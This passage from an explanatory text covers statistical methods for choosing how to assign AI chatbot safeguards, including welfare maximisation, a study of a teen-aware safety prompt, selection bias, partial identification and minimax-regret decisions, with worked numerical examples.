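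Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan use a penalty to decide how complicated a rule the data can support. The analyst groups the rules into lists of increasing complexity, finds the best rule on each list, and subtracts from its estimated welfare a penalty for how much that list tends to overfit. One version of the penalty measures how much welfare the best rule on a list would appear to produce in pure noise. To calculate it, the analyst randomly flips the sign of each user's contribution to the estimate, records the apparent welfare of the best-looking rule, repeats this many times, and doubles the average.

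For the ten users, this penalty is about 0.41 for the list of cutoffs and about 0.25 for the shorter list of rules that give everyone the same filter. Compared with the light filter for all, the best cutoff has an estimated gain of 0.40 and the strict filter for all has a gain of zero. After the penalties, the scores are roughly −0.01 and −0.25, so the company would still choose the cutoff, but without much evidence of any gain. A simpler way to penalize is to set aside part of the data and check each list's best rule on it. With either method, regret stays close to what it would be if the analyst had known in advance which list to use.

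A company may also want to know how good its chosen rule will be. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) subtract a multiple of the standard error from each rule's estimate and choose the rule with the highest result. The multiple is large enough that, with 95% confidence, no rule on the list has a true welfare below its reduced estimate. Because the bound holds for all the rules at once, it holds for whichever one the company selects.

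Suppose one rule has an estimated success rate of 80% with a standard error of 6 points, and another has 78% with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the company subtracts about 1.95 standard errors from each estimate. This leaves about 68% and 74%, so the company adopts the second rule and can report a success rate of at least 74%. Empirical welfare maximisation would have chosen the first rule because its original estimate is higher.

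The cautious choice has theoretical support when some options are measured much more precisely than others. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a bound on the ordinary method's regret that depends on the least precise estimate among all the options. With a large enough penalty, the bound depends only on the precision of the best options. Like a significance test, however, the penalty can favor a familiar safeguard over a new one that looks better, because a new safeguard with few users has a large standard error. That is a good reason to collect more data on the new safeguard before treating the result as final.

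### Limits on costs and false blocks

Many companies will want to rule out some assignments however good their average results look. If a limit depends on something known, the company can remove the rules that break it. For example, if human reviewers can check the conversations of only 5% of users, the method can search only among rules that select no more than 5%. If the chosen rule turns out to select more, Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that the available reviews go to a random subset of the eligible users, and they include the resulting loss in the estimate.

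A limit on false blocks is harder to handle because the company has to estimate false blocks from the same trial. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, studies this problem for public programmes whose costs are uncertain. Sun shows that choosing the best rule among those whose estimated cost is within the limit guarantees neither that its true cost is within the limit nor that it achieves the highest benefit available within that limit. No method can guarantee both across all plausible situations, even in very large samples. If the best rule lies almost exactly on the limit, the company cannot reliably tell from a trial which side it falls on.

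The company therefore has to decide which mistake it minds more. Suppose it wants at most 2 extra false blocks per 100 conversations, and its preferred rule has an estimated 1.8 with a standard error of 0.3. Sun's mistake-controlling rule requires high confidence that a rule stays within the limit. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 2.3, so the company would reject its preferred rule. Sun's trade-off rule assigns a penalty to each false block above the limit, and allows a rule to exceed the limit if the extra benefit outweighs the penalty.

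The two rules can lead to opposite policies. Sun applied both to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using data from a 2008 experiment in Oregon. Costs varied so much between households that the mistake-controlling rule set eligibility below its current level, while the trade-off rule expanded eligibility for many households, especially those with children. For false blocks, the trade-off rule seems the more natural choice, since 2.1 per hundred is hardly worse than 1.9.

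Technology companies often set several such limits, or guardrails. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding a rule that improves a main outcome while guaranteeing, with a chosen probability, that no guardrail outcome worsens by more than a set percentage. One standard approach is to choose a rule using half of the data and test it on the other half, but when effects are small, the test often fails to confirm the choice. Another is to test every candidate rule and correct for the number of tests, which makes each test very weak when there are many candidates.

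Cho and colleagues instead add random noise when they shortlist the promising rules, which limits how much any one user's data can influence the shortlist. This lets them use all the data for both steps with a smaller correction. In a test on text messages sent by a large consumer technology company, the method found acceptable rules up to four times as often as the alternatives. They have not tested it on AI safeguards, but the problem has the same form, with harmful answers as the main outcome and false blocks as a guardrail. If the data don't support a change, the company keeps its current rule.

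### A special prompt for teenagers

Age is an obvious basis for assigning safeguards, since an instruction that protects a 14-year-old may only hinder an adult. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on 18 chatbot systems. It identified the user as between 13 and 17 and directed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and professionals, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and refuse harmful requests.

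Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions that vary the teenager's behaviour, such as whether they accept or decline a suggestion of outside help. An AI model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and another model judged the replies against 22 safety criteria, such as recognising signs of suicide risk and not diagnosing an illness. The test produced 32,555 conversations, about half of them with the teen-aware prompt.

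The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, where a chatbot counts as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version. The rate fell for every system, but the size of the drop varied widely by area. The table pools the counts that Mock and colleagues report for each of the 18 systems.

| Area | Failure rate without prompt | Failure rate with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Acute harm and safeguarding | 37.1% | 24.5% |
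| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| AI identity and relationships | 51.8% | 14.3% |

With the prompt, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The prompt worked best on behaviour it explicitly discouraged, so it can't substitute for a safeguard that detects when a teenager is in danger.

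The simulated teenagers' behaviour also mattered. When they pushed back against a refusal, failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and still rose by 9.9 points with it. A rule that assigns safeguards only by age would miss this, and a company might do better to add a further safeguard once a user starts to argue with a refusal.

The judge's accuracy is a limitation. It agreed with the clinicians' majority view on 91% of the ratings that had one, but most of those ratings concerned whether a criterion applied. Only 58 tested how well it judged the replies, and agreement on those was moderate. The judge's errors matter more for the absolute failure rates than for the comparison between the two prompts, provided it makes similar errors with both.

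### What an age rule would need

These results cannot show who should get the prompt. Every simulated user was a teenager, and the study measured safety failures but not how much useful help the prompt removed. A company that applied empirical welfare maximisation to these data alone would turn the prompt on for everyone, because the data include only the prompt's benefits.

The company would also need outcomes for adults, including the medical questions the chatbot refused to answer and the adults who left. It also needs data on the information it will have when it assigns the prompt, usually an estimate of age. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each user is under 18. If the prompt's benefit to a teenager is ten times its harm to an adult, the prompt is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Among users at that threshold, ten adults get the teen prompt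 for every teenager who does. If the company waited until a user was more likely than not to be a teenager, it would leave many teenagers without the prompt.

This calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the safeguard's benefits and drawbacks don't vary with the score. A randomised trial on users with different scores would avoid both assumptions by directly estimating how each cutoff performs. The company would still need to know participants' true ages if it counts harm to a teenager more heavily than the same harm to an adult.

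The company can run the trial without withholding protection from users who are almost certainly teenagers. The difference in welfare between a cutoff of 10% and one of 50% depends only on users who score between the two. The company could give the prompt to everyone above 50%, give it to nobody below 10%, and randomise in between. It could then compare all the cutoffs in that range, but would learn nothing about cutoffs outside it.

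Simulation has an advantage over such a trial because researchers can run the same scenario with and without the prompt. But the 32,555 conversations were built on 106 scenarios, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated conversations would. The prompt's benefit also depends on the mix of scenarios, which reflects what the clinicians chose to write. If 60% of the applicable ratings concerned relationships, 30% medical boundaries and 10% acute harm, the prompt would lower the failure rate by about 28 points. If the shares for relationships and acute harm were swapped, the reduction would be about 16 points. A company that knows what its teenage users talk about can reweight the results to match, as Kitagawa and Tetenov describe for any population that differs from the one in the trial. But reweighting can't show how real teenagers would respond, and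 they may move to another chatbot or lie about their age.

Lying would undermine a rule that assigns safeguards by user characteristics. Kitagawa and Tetenov warn that welfare estimates stop being valid if people can change their characteristics to get the treatment they want. They used education and earnings in the job-training example partly because officials can generally verify them. A chatbot that infers age from writing style gives teenagers a reason to write like adults. The company would therefore have to repeat the trial after users learned how the rule works.

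### The objection to unequal treatment

Some people will object to any rule that gives users different safeguards. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager loses access to ordinary medical information and may find the mistake insulting. Two users with nearly identical scores can also get different safeguards if the cutoff falls between them.

However, the same filter does not serve everyone equally well, as the health professionals in the earlier example show. Users can reasonably expect any difference in their safeguards to have a good reason that they would accept. Age is easier to justify as a reason for a teen-aware prompt than for most products, since the users' age is why the prompt exists. In the job-training study, Kitagawa and Tetenov left out race, gender and age even though benefits might vary with them, because policymakers usually cannot use them to decide who gets help.

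Leaving out a characteristic may not remove its effects. If an age model more often mistakes adults who write in a second language for teenagers, those adults will be wrongly blocked more often. A company can add a limit on such differences to its constraints. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, gives the example of requiring that the same share of people be treated in each racial group. Sun shows how to limit differences in false positive rates between groups, using an algorithm that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The company would need to know which group each person belongs to, at least for the people in its trial.

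Kitagawa and colleagues' method addresses the complaint about cutoffs by giving similar people similar chances of getting the safeguard. But like any random split, it assigns the weaker protection by chance. That may be acceptable when both options are good filters, but it is hard to defend to the parents of a 14-year-old whose chatbot did not get the safer prompt.

Empirical welfare maximisation can estimate how much is lost by treating everyone alike, by comparing the best rule that does so with the best rule that does not. In the job-training study, the estimated loss was $251 per person before costs, though the true figure may well be lower because of the winner's curse. A company that finds a similarly small and uncertain gain from unequal treatment has a good reason to keep one safeguard for everyone, since a single safeguard is easier to explain and gives users nothing to manipulate.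 If the gain is large, the company could adopt the unequal rule and give adults a quick way to prove their age.

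## What can be learned when users chose their own safeguard?

Companies usually have far more data from everyday use than from trials. If the chatbot company lets people pick a filter in their settings, it can compare thousands of users on each filter without running an experiment. But people who pick different filters may also differ in ways that affect their conversations, which would distort the comparison. Statisticians call this distortion selection bias.

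### Novices and experts

Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 users with no medical training (novices) and 1,000 health professionals (experts). Each user chooses between the old filter and a new one. The numbers are invented.

| | Chose the new filter | Good outcomes, new filter | Good outcomes, old filter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 of 1,000 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Experts | 800 of 1,000 | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
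| Everyone | 1,000 of 2,000 | 87.6% | 70.0% | 17.6 points |

The new filter looks 17.6 points better overall, but it is 5 points better for novices and 2 points better for experts. The two groups are the same size, so the average benefit is 3.5 points. The other 14.1 points are selection bias, because experts do well with either filter and most of them chose the new one.

Selection bias can also make a good safeguard look harmful. If 800 novices and 200 experts had chosen the new filter and the success rates had stayed the same, it would have looked 10.6 points worse than the old one despite being better for both groups.

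### Adjusting for who chose what

The company can correct for expertise if unconfoundedness holds. Here that means that if all novices had used the same filter, whichever one it was, those who chose the new filter would have done as well on average as those who didn't. The same must be true of experts. One method is inverse propensity weighting, as in the earlier ten-user trial, but the probabilities were known in that trial and here the company estimates them from users' choices. One in five novices chose the new filter, so each novice who chose it counts five times. Four in five experts chose it, so each of those experts counts 1.25 times. The weighted success rate is 81% for the new filter and 77.5% for the old one, which gives the correct gap of 3.5 points.

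With two groups, the company can estimate these probabilities by counting. With dozens of characteristics it needs a statistical model, and any error in the model distorts the weights. It could instead use a model that predicts each user's outcome under each filter, but that model may also be wrong. A doubly robust score combines the two models:

$$\Gamma_i = \mu_1(X_i) - \mu_0(X_i) + \frac{D_i - e(X_i)}{e(X_i)\,(1 - e(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i - \mu_{D_i}(X_i)\big).$$

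Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes under the new and old filters, $D_i$ is 1 if user $i$ chose the new filter and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is the propensity score. The first part is the predicted benefit for that user. The second part corrects it by the difference between the user's actual and predicted outcomes, with more weight on users who made an unusual choice. For a novice who chose the new filter and did well, the score is 0.05 + 5 × 0.30 = 1.55. If the novice did badly, it is 0.05 − 5 × 0.70 = −3.45. Individual scores vary widely, but they average 0.05 across the 200 novices on the new filter, which is the true benefit.

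The average score is correct if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. Suppose the outcome model leaves out expertise and predicts 87.6% for everyone on the new filter and 70% for everyone on the old one. With the correct propensity scores, the estimate is still 3.5 points. It is also 3.5 points if the outcome model is correct but the propensity model wrongly assigns everyone a 50% chance of choosing the new filter. If both models leave out expertise, the estimate goes back to 17.6 points.

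Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, use these scores to extend empirical welfare maximisation to data from people who chose for themselves. From its list of rules, the company picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(2\pi(X_i) - 1\big)\,\Gamma_i,$$

where $\pi(X_i)$ is 1 if the rule gives user $i$ the new filter and 0 if it does not. A rule thus gains by including users with positive scores and leaving out those with negative ones. The scores depend on differences between outcomes, so adding a constant to every outcome no longer changes the choice, as it did in the ten-user example.

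Suppose the new filter also causes extra false blocks, which the company counts as equal to losing 3 good outcomes per 100 users. The net benefit is 2 points for novices and −1 point for experts. The best rule is to give the new filter only to novices, although most of them turned it down.

If the company puts estimated propensity scores into Kitagawa and Tetenov's method, errors in those estimates can make regret shrink more slowly as the data grow. Athey and Wager show that doubly robust scores restore the usual rate, $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the measure of how flexible the list of rules is. Roughly, it is enough for the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than ordinary sampling error. For example, with 16 times as many users, sampling error falls to a quarter. If each model's error falls to a little under half, their product falls to under a quarter.

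The company must also compute each user's score with models fitted to other users' data, so that the models don't memorise the outcomes they should predict. Athey and Wager's guarantee applies only to large samples, and they give no formula for how large a sample must be. A company with a few hundred users has less assurance than a small randomised trial would give it.

Self-selection also makes the estimate less precise. Few novices tried the new filter and few experts kept the old one, so the 2,000 users in the example give an estimate about as precise as one from a trial of 1,280 users, randomised evenly between the two filters within each group.

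### When almost nobody in a group uses one option

Adjustment requires every kind of user to have had some chance of choosing each filter, a condition called overlap. If only two novices had chosen the new filter, each would stand for 500 people, and a different outcome for one of them would change the new filter's overall success rate by 25 percentage points.

If no novice had chosen it, the weight would require dividing by zero. A prediction model would still produce an answer for novices, but only by assuming that they resemble experts in some way. The company could limit its conclusions to experts, or allow for every possible success rate among novices. The new filter's overall success rate would then lie between 46% and 96%, compared with 77.5% for the old one. (For a safeguard that nobody has used yet, overlap fails for every kind of user.)

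Automatic rules can cause the same problem. If the software always puts high-risk users in strict mode, the data contain no high-risk users in light mode, no matter how many users the company has.

### Reasons the company did not record

Even with perfect overlap, the company can adjust only for characteristics it has recorded. A user who knows they tend to panic about symptoms may choose the strict filter, and a company that doesn't record anxiety can't adjust for it. The company can't tell from usage data whether such unrecorded differences exist, because it never sees how the anxious user would have done on the other filter.

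The statistician Donald Rubin has argued that the assumption becomes more plausible as researchers record more background characteristics. Dominitz and Manski reply that this may be true in some settings, but there is no general reason to expect it. Adjusting for an additional characteristic can even increase the bias.

Suppose strict and light modes work equally well. Careful users do well 90% of the time and careless users 70%, but the company doesn't know who is careful. It preselects a mode at random for each of its 2,000 users, half of whom are careful. One in five careful users with light mode preselected switches to strict, and one in five careless users with strict mode preselected switches to light.

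A simple comparison makes strict mode look 4 points better. Adjusting for which mode the company preselected raises the apparent advantage to 11 points. Among users with the same preselected mode, only those who switched are on the other mode, and they switched because of how careful they are.

### How wide the range is without assumptions

If the company doesn't trust unconfoundedness, it can work out what the data imply without assuming anything about why people chose as they did. Suppose 30% of users chose strict mode and the rest chose light mode, and that 90% of the strict-mode users and 80% of the light-mode users did well. The simple difference is 10 percentage points.

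If everyone had been in strict mode, the 30% who chose it would have contributed 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the overall success rate. Nobody knows how the other 70% would have done, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.27, if they all did badly, to 0.97, if they all did well. By the same reasoning, the success rate with everyone in light mode lies between 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. The effect of strict mode is therefore between

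$$0.27 - 0.86 = -0.59 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.97 - 0.56 = 0.41.$$

Manski derived worst-case bounds of this kind around 1990. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the range is always exactly 1 wide. Each user's outcome is missing for the mode they didn't choose, so the missing shares for the two modes add up to 100%. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. As with the bounds on the harm rate, more users would not narrow it.

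As Byambadalai (2022), in *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness*, points out, these bounds always include zero. Usage data therefore can't show which option is better on average without some assumption about users or their choices. (How to choose when the range includes both gains and losses is a separate problem.)

### A randomised default

The company can narrow the range by choosing each user's default mode at random and letting users switch. The default then serves as an instrument, meaning that it influences which mode people use but is unrelated to how they would fare under either one. In the example with careful and careless users, 80% of the users given each default do well, which correctly shows that the modes are equally good.

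Suppose 80% of users with the strict default stay in strict mode, and 85% of those who stay do well. Of the users with the light default, 90% stay in light mode, and 80% of those do well. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the company can use the first group to estimate how all users would do in strict mode, but it doesn't know how the 20% who left would have done there. The success rate in strict mode is 0.68 if none of them would have done well and 0.88 if all of them would have. The same reasoning puts the rate in light mode between 0.72 and 0.82. The effect of strict mode is now between −0.14 and 0.16.

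This range is 0.30 wide, the sum of the shares of users who switched away from their defaults. The company could narrow it by making switching slightly harder, but that would also take some choice away from users.

If the company plans to introduce strict mode as a default that people can change, it can compare everyone who got each default, whatever they did afterwards, without using these bounds. Suppose 83.5% of users with the strict default did well, compared with 80% of those with the light default. The gain from changing the default is then 3.5 percentage points. This estimate is a good guide as long as users switch about as often after the launch as they did in the trial. The company needs to know how the people who switched would have fared otherwise only if it wants to make strict mode compulsory.

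Economists often estimate a different quantity by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. The strict default raised the share of users in strict mode from 10% to 80%, so the result is 3.5/0.7 = 5 points. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of their default, this is the average effect on people who stay with whichever default they get. The effect seems relevant to choosing a default, since those are the people whose mode would change, although Dominitz and Manski consider such effects irrelevant to decisions. But the company can't identify these people in advance, and the figure doesn't measure the effect on people who would insist on one mode.

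Extending the 5 points to everyone requires another assumption. With an instrument like this one, Athey and Wager assume that the effect is the same for all users with the same recorded characteristics. Sasaki and Ura (2020), in *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects*, allow it to depend on how reluctant someone is to use strict mode. They add up the effects across all levels of reluctance, from people who would use it at the slightest prompt to those who almost never would. Unless the company varies its prompts enough to move use from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, it has to extrapolate some of these effects.

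An instrument can also fail if it affects outcomes other than by changing which safeguard people use. If a strict default makes people think the chatbot is dangerous, they may check its answers more carefully even after switching to light mode. The company would then wrongly attribute the extra checking to the strict filter.

### Assumptions about who benefits

If the company could assume that strict mode never makes anyone worse off, the range from −0.59 to 0.41 would shrink to between 0 and 0.41. This monotonicity assumption is rarely credible for a filter, because false blocks make some users worse off.

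The company could instead assume that all users picked the mode that suited them best. Strict mode would then be no worse than light mode for the 30% who chose it and no better for the other 70%, and making it compulsory would have an effect between −0.56 and 0.27. The company still wouldn't know whether that effect was positive or negative, but it wouldn't need to, because letting people choose would be at least as good as imposing either mode. One reason to doubt the assumption is that the Turkish students misjudged how much their AI tutors had helped them.

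A weaker assumption is about how groups of users compare. In the example of novices and experts, the company might assume only that experts would do at least as well as novices, on average, under either filter. At least 52% of novices would do well with the old filter, because 80% of them chose it and 65% of those did well. Under the assumption, at least 52% of experts would do well with it too, whereas the data on experts alone guarantee only 18%. Without assumptions, the range runs from −0.41 to 0.59. The higher minimum for experts and a small adjustment for the new filter lower the top of the range to 0.42.

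Byambadalai applied such assumptions to the American job-training study that Kitagawa and Tetenov used. The programme offered training to people chosen at random, but about a third of them didn't take it. Byambadalai asked how much average earnings over 30 months would change if a programme for people with at most 11 years of education also trained those with 12.

| Assumption | Lowest estimated gain | Highest estimated gain |
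|---|---|---|
| None | −$31,423 | $36,928 |
| Training never lowers anyone's earnings | $0 | $36,928 |
| The random offer affects earnings only through training | −$2,486 | $20,787 |
| Both of the above | $0 | $20,787 |
| People who earned more before would also earn at least as much afterwards, on average, with or without training | $3,569 | $36,616 |

The range without assumptions is so wide partly because Byambadalai allowed unseen earnings to be as high as $160,000, when the average was about $16,000. Randomising the offer cut the width by about two-thirds. Only the assumption about past earnings, used on its own, gave a positive lower limit. Byambadalai reports no confidence interval for that limit.

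### Limits on hidden confounding

Unconfoundedness assumes that hidden traits had no influence on users' choices beyond what the recorded characteristics explain, while the worst-case bounds allow them unlimited influence. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases in between. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call worst-case bounds highly conservative, because they ignore what the company does know about how people choose. They used a model with a parameter, written here as $\Lambda$, that limits how much hidden traits can change the odds of choosing an option:

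$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\text{odds given recorded and hidden traits}}{\text{odds given recorded characteristics only}} \le \Lambda.$$

One novice in five chose the new filter, which is odds of 1 to 4. With $\Lambda = 2$, hidden traits could make a particular novice's odds as low as 1 to 8 or as high as 1 to 2, which is a chance between 11% and 33%. Setting $\Lambda$ to 1 is the same as assuming unconfoundedness.

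In the earlier case, 30% of users chose strict mode, and 10% of them did badly. With $\Lambda = 2$, between 5% and 20% of the users who chose light mode would have done badly in strict mode. Of the users who chose light mode, 20% did badly with it, so between 10% and 40% of the strict-mode users would have done badly in light mode. Combining these limits gives the third row of the table.

| Limit $\Lambda$ | Lowest effect of strict mode | Highest effect of strict mode |
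|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.23 | 0.35 |
| No limit | −0.59 | 0.41 |

The company can therefore report that strict mode is better on average unless hidden traits change the odds by more than a factor of 2. Readers can then judge whether that much confounding is likely.

The example of novices and experts is much more fragile. The average benefit of 3.5 points could vanish if hidden traits changed the odds of choosing the new filter by a factor of only about 1.18. By comparison, expertise changed those odds by a factor of 4, from even overall to 1 to 4 for novices and 4 to 1 for experts.

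*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing $\Lambda$ by this kind of comparison, leaving out each recorded characteristic in turn and checking how much the estimated odds change. This gives a sense of scale, but the hidden traits may matter more than the recorded ones. If an instrument is available, the company can also set $\Lambda$ so that the bounds are about as conservative as the instrument's.

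Kallus and Zhou's bounds are wider than necessary because they include effects that the data and the limit on confounding together rule out. Jin and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds and combine them with doubly robust scores. In the job-training study, the standard method recommends training nearly everyone. The more confounding Jin and colleagues allow for, the more their method favours people with more education and low previous earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the standard method recommends enrolling no children, while theirs gives priority to children with lower family incomes and less-educated mothers.

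*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar method on simulated data, where the truth is known. The table shows how much each method's rule improved outcomes over random assignment.

| True strength of confounding ($\Lambda$) | Standard doubly robust method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
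| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The cautious methods did slightly worse than the standard one when confounding was weak, but the standard method was barely better than chance when confounding was strong. Hess and colleagues gave the two cautious methods the correct value of $\Lambda$, which a company would not know. In a separate test, though, their own method still beat the standard one when they gave it a wrong value.

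They also tested their method on a real trial of stroke treatments, after removing some patients according to their blood pressure and then hiding the readings. The method did best with $\Lambda$ at 24, although by a rough calculation the hidden readings changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of about 3 at most. They could identify the best setting only because they had the original randomised data to check against.

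### Users who leave

Randomised trials have a milder version of the same problem when people drop out. Suppose the company randomly assigns users to a strict or a light filter, and 10% of those on the strict filter leave before it can record an outcome, compared with 4% on the light one. Of the users who stay, 85% do well on the strict filter and 82% on the light one, so the strict filter seems 3 points better.

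Dominitz and Manski apply the same worst-case reasoning to missing outcomes. The strict filter's true success rate is between 76.5% (0.9 × 0.85), if everyone who left did badly, and 86.5%, if they all did well. The light filter's is between 78.7% and 82.7%. The strict filter could therefore be anywhere from 6.2 percentage points worse than the light one to 7.8 points better. If the company counts leaving itself as a bad outcome, the strict filter is 2.2 points worse, so how the company scores departures reverses the result.

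The company could also assume a limit on how much the people who left would have differed from those who stayed. If they would have done worse, but by no more than 30 points, the strict filter's advantage is between 0 and 4.2 points. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption. It is more believable than assuming no difference, but it gives only a range. Stronger assumptions give more definite conclusions that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

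The problem is far worse when most outcomes are missing. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, without assumptions about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A company that judges its filters by users' ratings has a similar problem if users rate only one conversation in a hundred.

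Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI will solve this problem. In their view, machine-learning researchers mostly delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with artificial values, assuming that people with missing data resemble the rest. They report finding no work in the field that used weaker assumptions to produce a range of possible answers. The methods of Kallus and Zhou and of Hess and colleagues do use weaker assumptions, at least about the outcomes users would have had under the other option.

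They also claim, more broadly, that AI on its current path will not become better than people at finding credible assumptions. They base this on a review of published methods and did not test any AI model on the task, and they accept that some future approach might succeed. Their warning about large datasets doesn't depend on this forecast, because recording more facts about the users who stayed does not show what happened to those who left.

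Contacting the people who left would narrow the range, but enlarging the trial would not. If half of those who left replied, the share of missing outcomes would fall to 5% on the strict filter and 2% on the light one, and the range would shrink from 14 points to 7.

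## How should one choose when the data cannot show which safeguard is better?

A company may have to pick a safeguard before it can narrow the range of possible effects. In the example of strict and light modes, usage data showed only that requiring strict mode for everyone, rather than light mode, would change the success rate by between −0.59 and 0.41. Opocher calls this kind of problem ambiguity, to distinguish it from sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows.

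### When the company knows the range

Suppose first that the company has so many users that it knows this range exactly. Light mode is the old safeguard and strict mode is the new one. Let $L < 0$ be the lowest possible effect of strict mode and $U > 0$ the highest. The company gives strict mode to a random share $a$ of its users.

If the true effect is $U$, everyone should have had strict mode, and the company's regret is $(1-a)U$. If the true effect is $L$, nobody should have had it, and the regret is $-aL$. Effects in between cause smaller losses. Raising $a$ lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

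$$(1-a)U = -aL, \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = \frac{U}{U-L}.$$

For the range from −0.59 to 0.41, the share is 41%. The largest regret is 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.24.

If the company must use one mode for everyone, the largest regret is 0.59 for strict mode and 0.41 for light mode, so it keeps light mode even though the users who chose strict mode did 10 points better in the raw comparison. Under maximin, the company also keeps light mode, whether or not it can split its users, because the lowest possible success rate is 0.56 in light mode and 0.27 in strict mode.

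*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* defends splitting users between modes as a form of diversification. Putting everyone in one mode avoids one kind of mistake but leaves the company fully exposed to the other. A split guarantees some loss but limits its size. The loss is limited only if the company actually splits its users. If it instead tossed one weighted coin to pick a mode for everybody, its average regret would still be at most 0.24, but it could lose 0.59.

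Without any assumptions about the missing outcomes, the 41% is the share of all users who chose strict mode and did well (27%) plus the share who chose light mode and did badly (14%). The result therefore depends heavily on how many users chose each mode. If 90% had chosen strict mode, with the same success rates, the formula would assign strict mode to 83% of users. The company would then know more about how strict mode performs and much less about light mode.

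Better data or stronger assumptions change both the choice and the possible loss. The table applies the formula to three ranges from the earlier examples.

| Basis for the range | Effect of strict mode | Share given strict mode | Largest regret with a split | Choice without a split, and its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data alone | −0.59 to 0.41 | 41% | 0.24 | Light, 0.41 |
| Hidden traits change the odds of choosing strict mode by at most a factor of 5 | −0.23 to 0.35 | 60% | 0.14 | Strict, 0.23 |
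| Randomised default | −0.14 to 0.16 | 53% | 0.07 | Strict, 0.14 |

Randomising the default makes little difference to the split but reduces the largest regret by more than two-thirds. A company in the situation shown in the first row would probably gain more from randomising the default for a few weeks than from debating which criterion to use.

### When the trial differs from the launch

Even a well-run randomised trial can fail to show which safeguard is better. Suppose the chatbot company tests a new filter on people who signed up to try unreleased features, but plans to launch it for everyone. The volunteers may know more about chatbots than other users, so the filter may affect them differently.

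Stoye (2012) studied this problem in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*. The trial gives an estimate $Y$ of the effect on the volunteers, with standard error $\sigma$. The company assumes that the effect after the launch is within $k$ of the effect on the volunteers. However large the trial, the effect after the launch could therefore lie anywhere in a range of width $2k$.

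If $k$ is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ standard errors, the minimax-regret rule is still to launch for everyone when the estimate is positive and for nobody when it is negative. If $k$ is larger, one minimax-regret rule is to give the new filter to a share of users equal to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi-\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point.

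Suppose the standard error is 2 percentage points. If the company is sure that the two effects differ by no more than 2.5 points, it can follow the sign of the estimate. If they might differ by as much as 5 points and the estimated gain is 3 points, a company using the formula would give the new filter to 81% of users.

On average, the formula has the same effect as adding random noise to the estimate and then following the sign of the result. The added noise brings the total noise, including the trial's sampling error, up to about $0.8k$. Sampling error in a small trial already makes the decision unpredictable enough to serve as a hedge, but the company has to add the unpredictability itself when the trial is large.

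Even a very precise trial doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the filter has no effect on the volunteers, and a fair coin decides whether it will help or harm other users by 5 points. The trial can't show which is true. Whatever share of users get the filter, the company loses an average of 2.5 points over the two cases, compared with the better choice in each. Every rule therefore has a largest regret of at least $k/2$.

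With $k$ at 5 points, the company reaches this minimum when the standard error is about 4 points, which takes at most about 630 users, split equally. Adding more users still reduces regret in other states of nature, but not the maximum regret. Recruiting a more representative group would reduce the maximum. If that lowered $k$ from 5 points to 3, the lowest achievable maximum regret would fall from 2.5 points to 1.5.

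The company cannot estimate $k$ from the trial itself, but it could do so by comparing its past trials with what happened after each launch, allowing for sampling error in both. Without such a record, it has to choose $k$ by judgement, and it should report how the decision changes with $k$.

### Too many acceptable rules

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) tests three standard criteria on problems of this kind. All three work less well than when a trial measures the right effect.

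The weakest criterion rejects only dominated rules, meaning those for which another rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. In an ordinary trial with normally distributed errors, this leaves only rules that adopt the new option when the estimate exceeds some cutoff. When the trial has limited validity, the criterion rejects no rules, not even launching the filter only if the trial goes badly.

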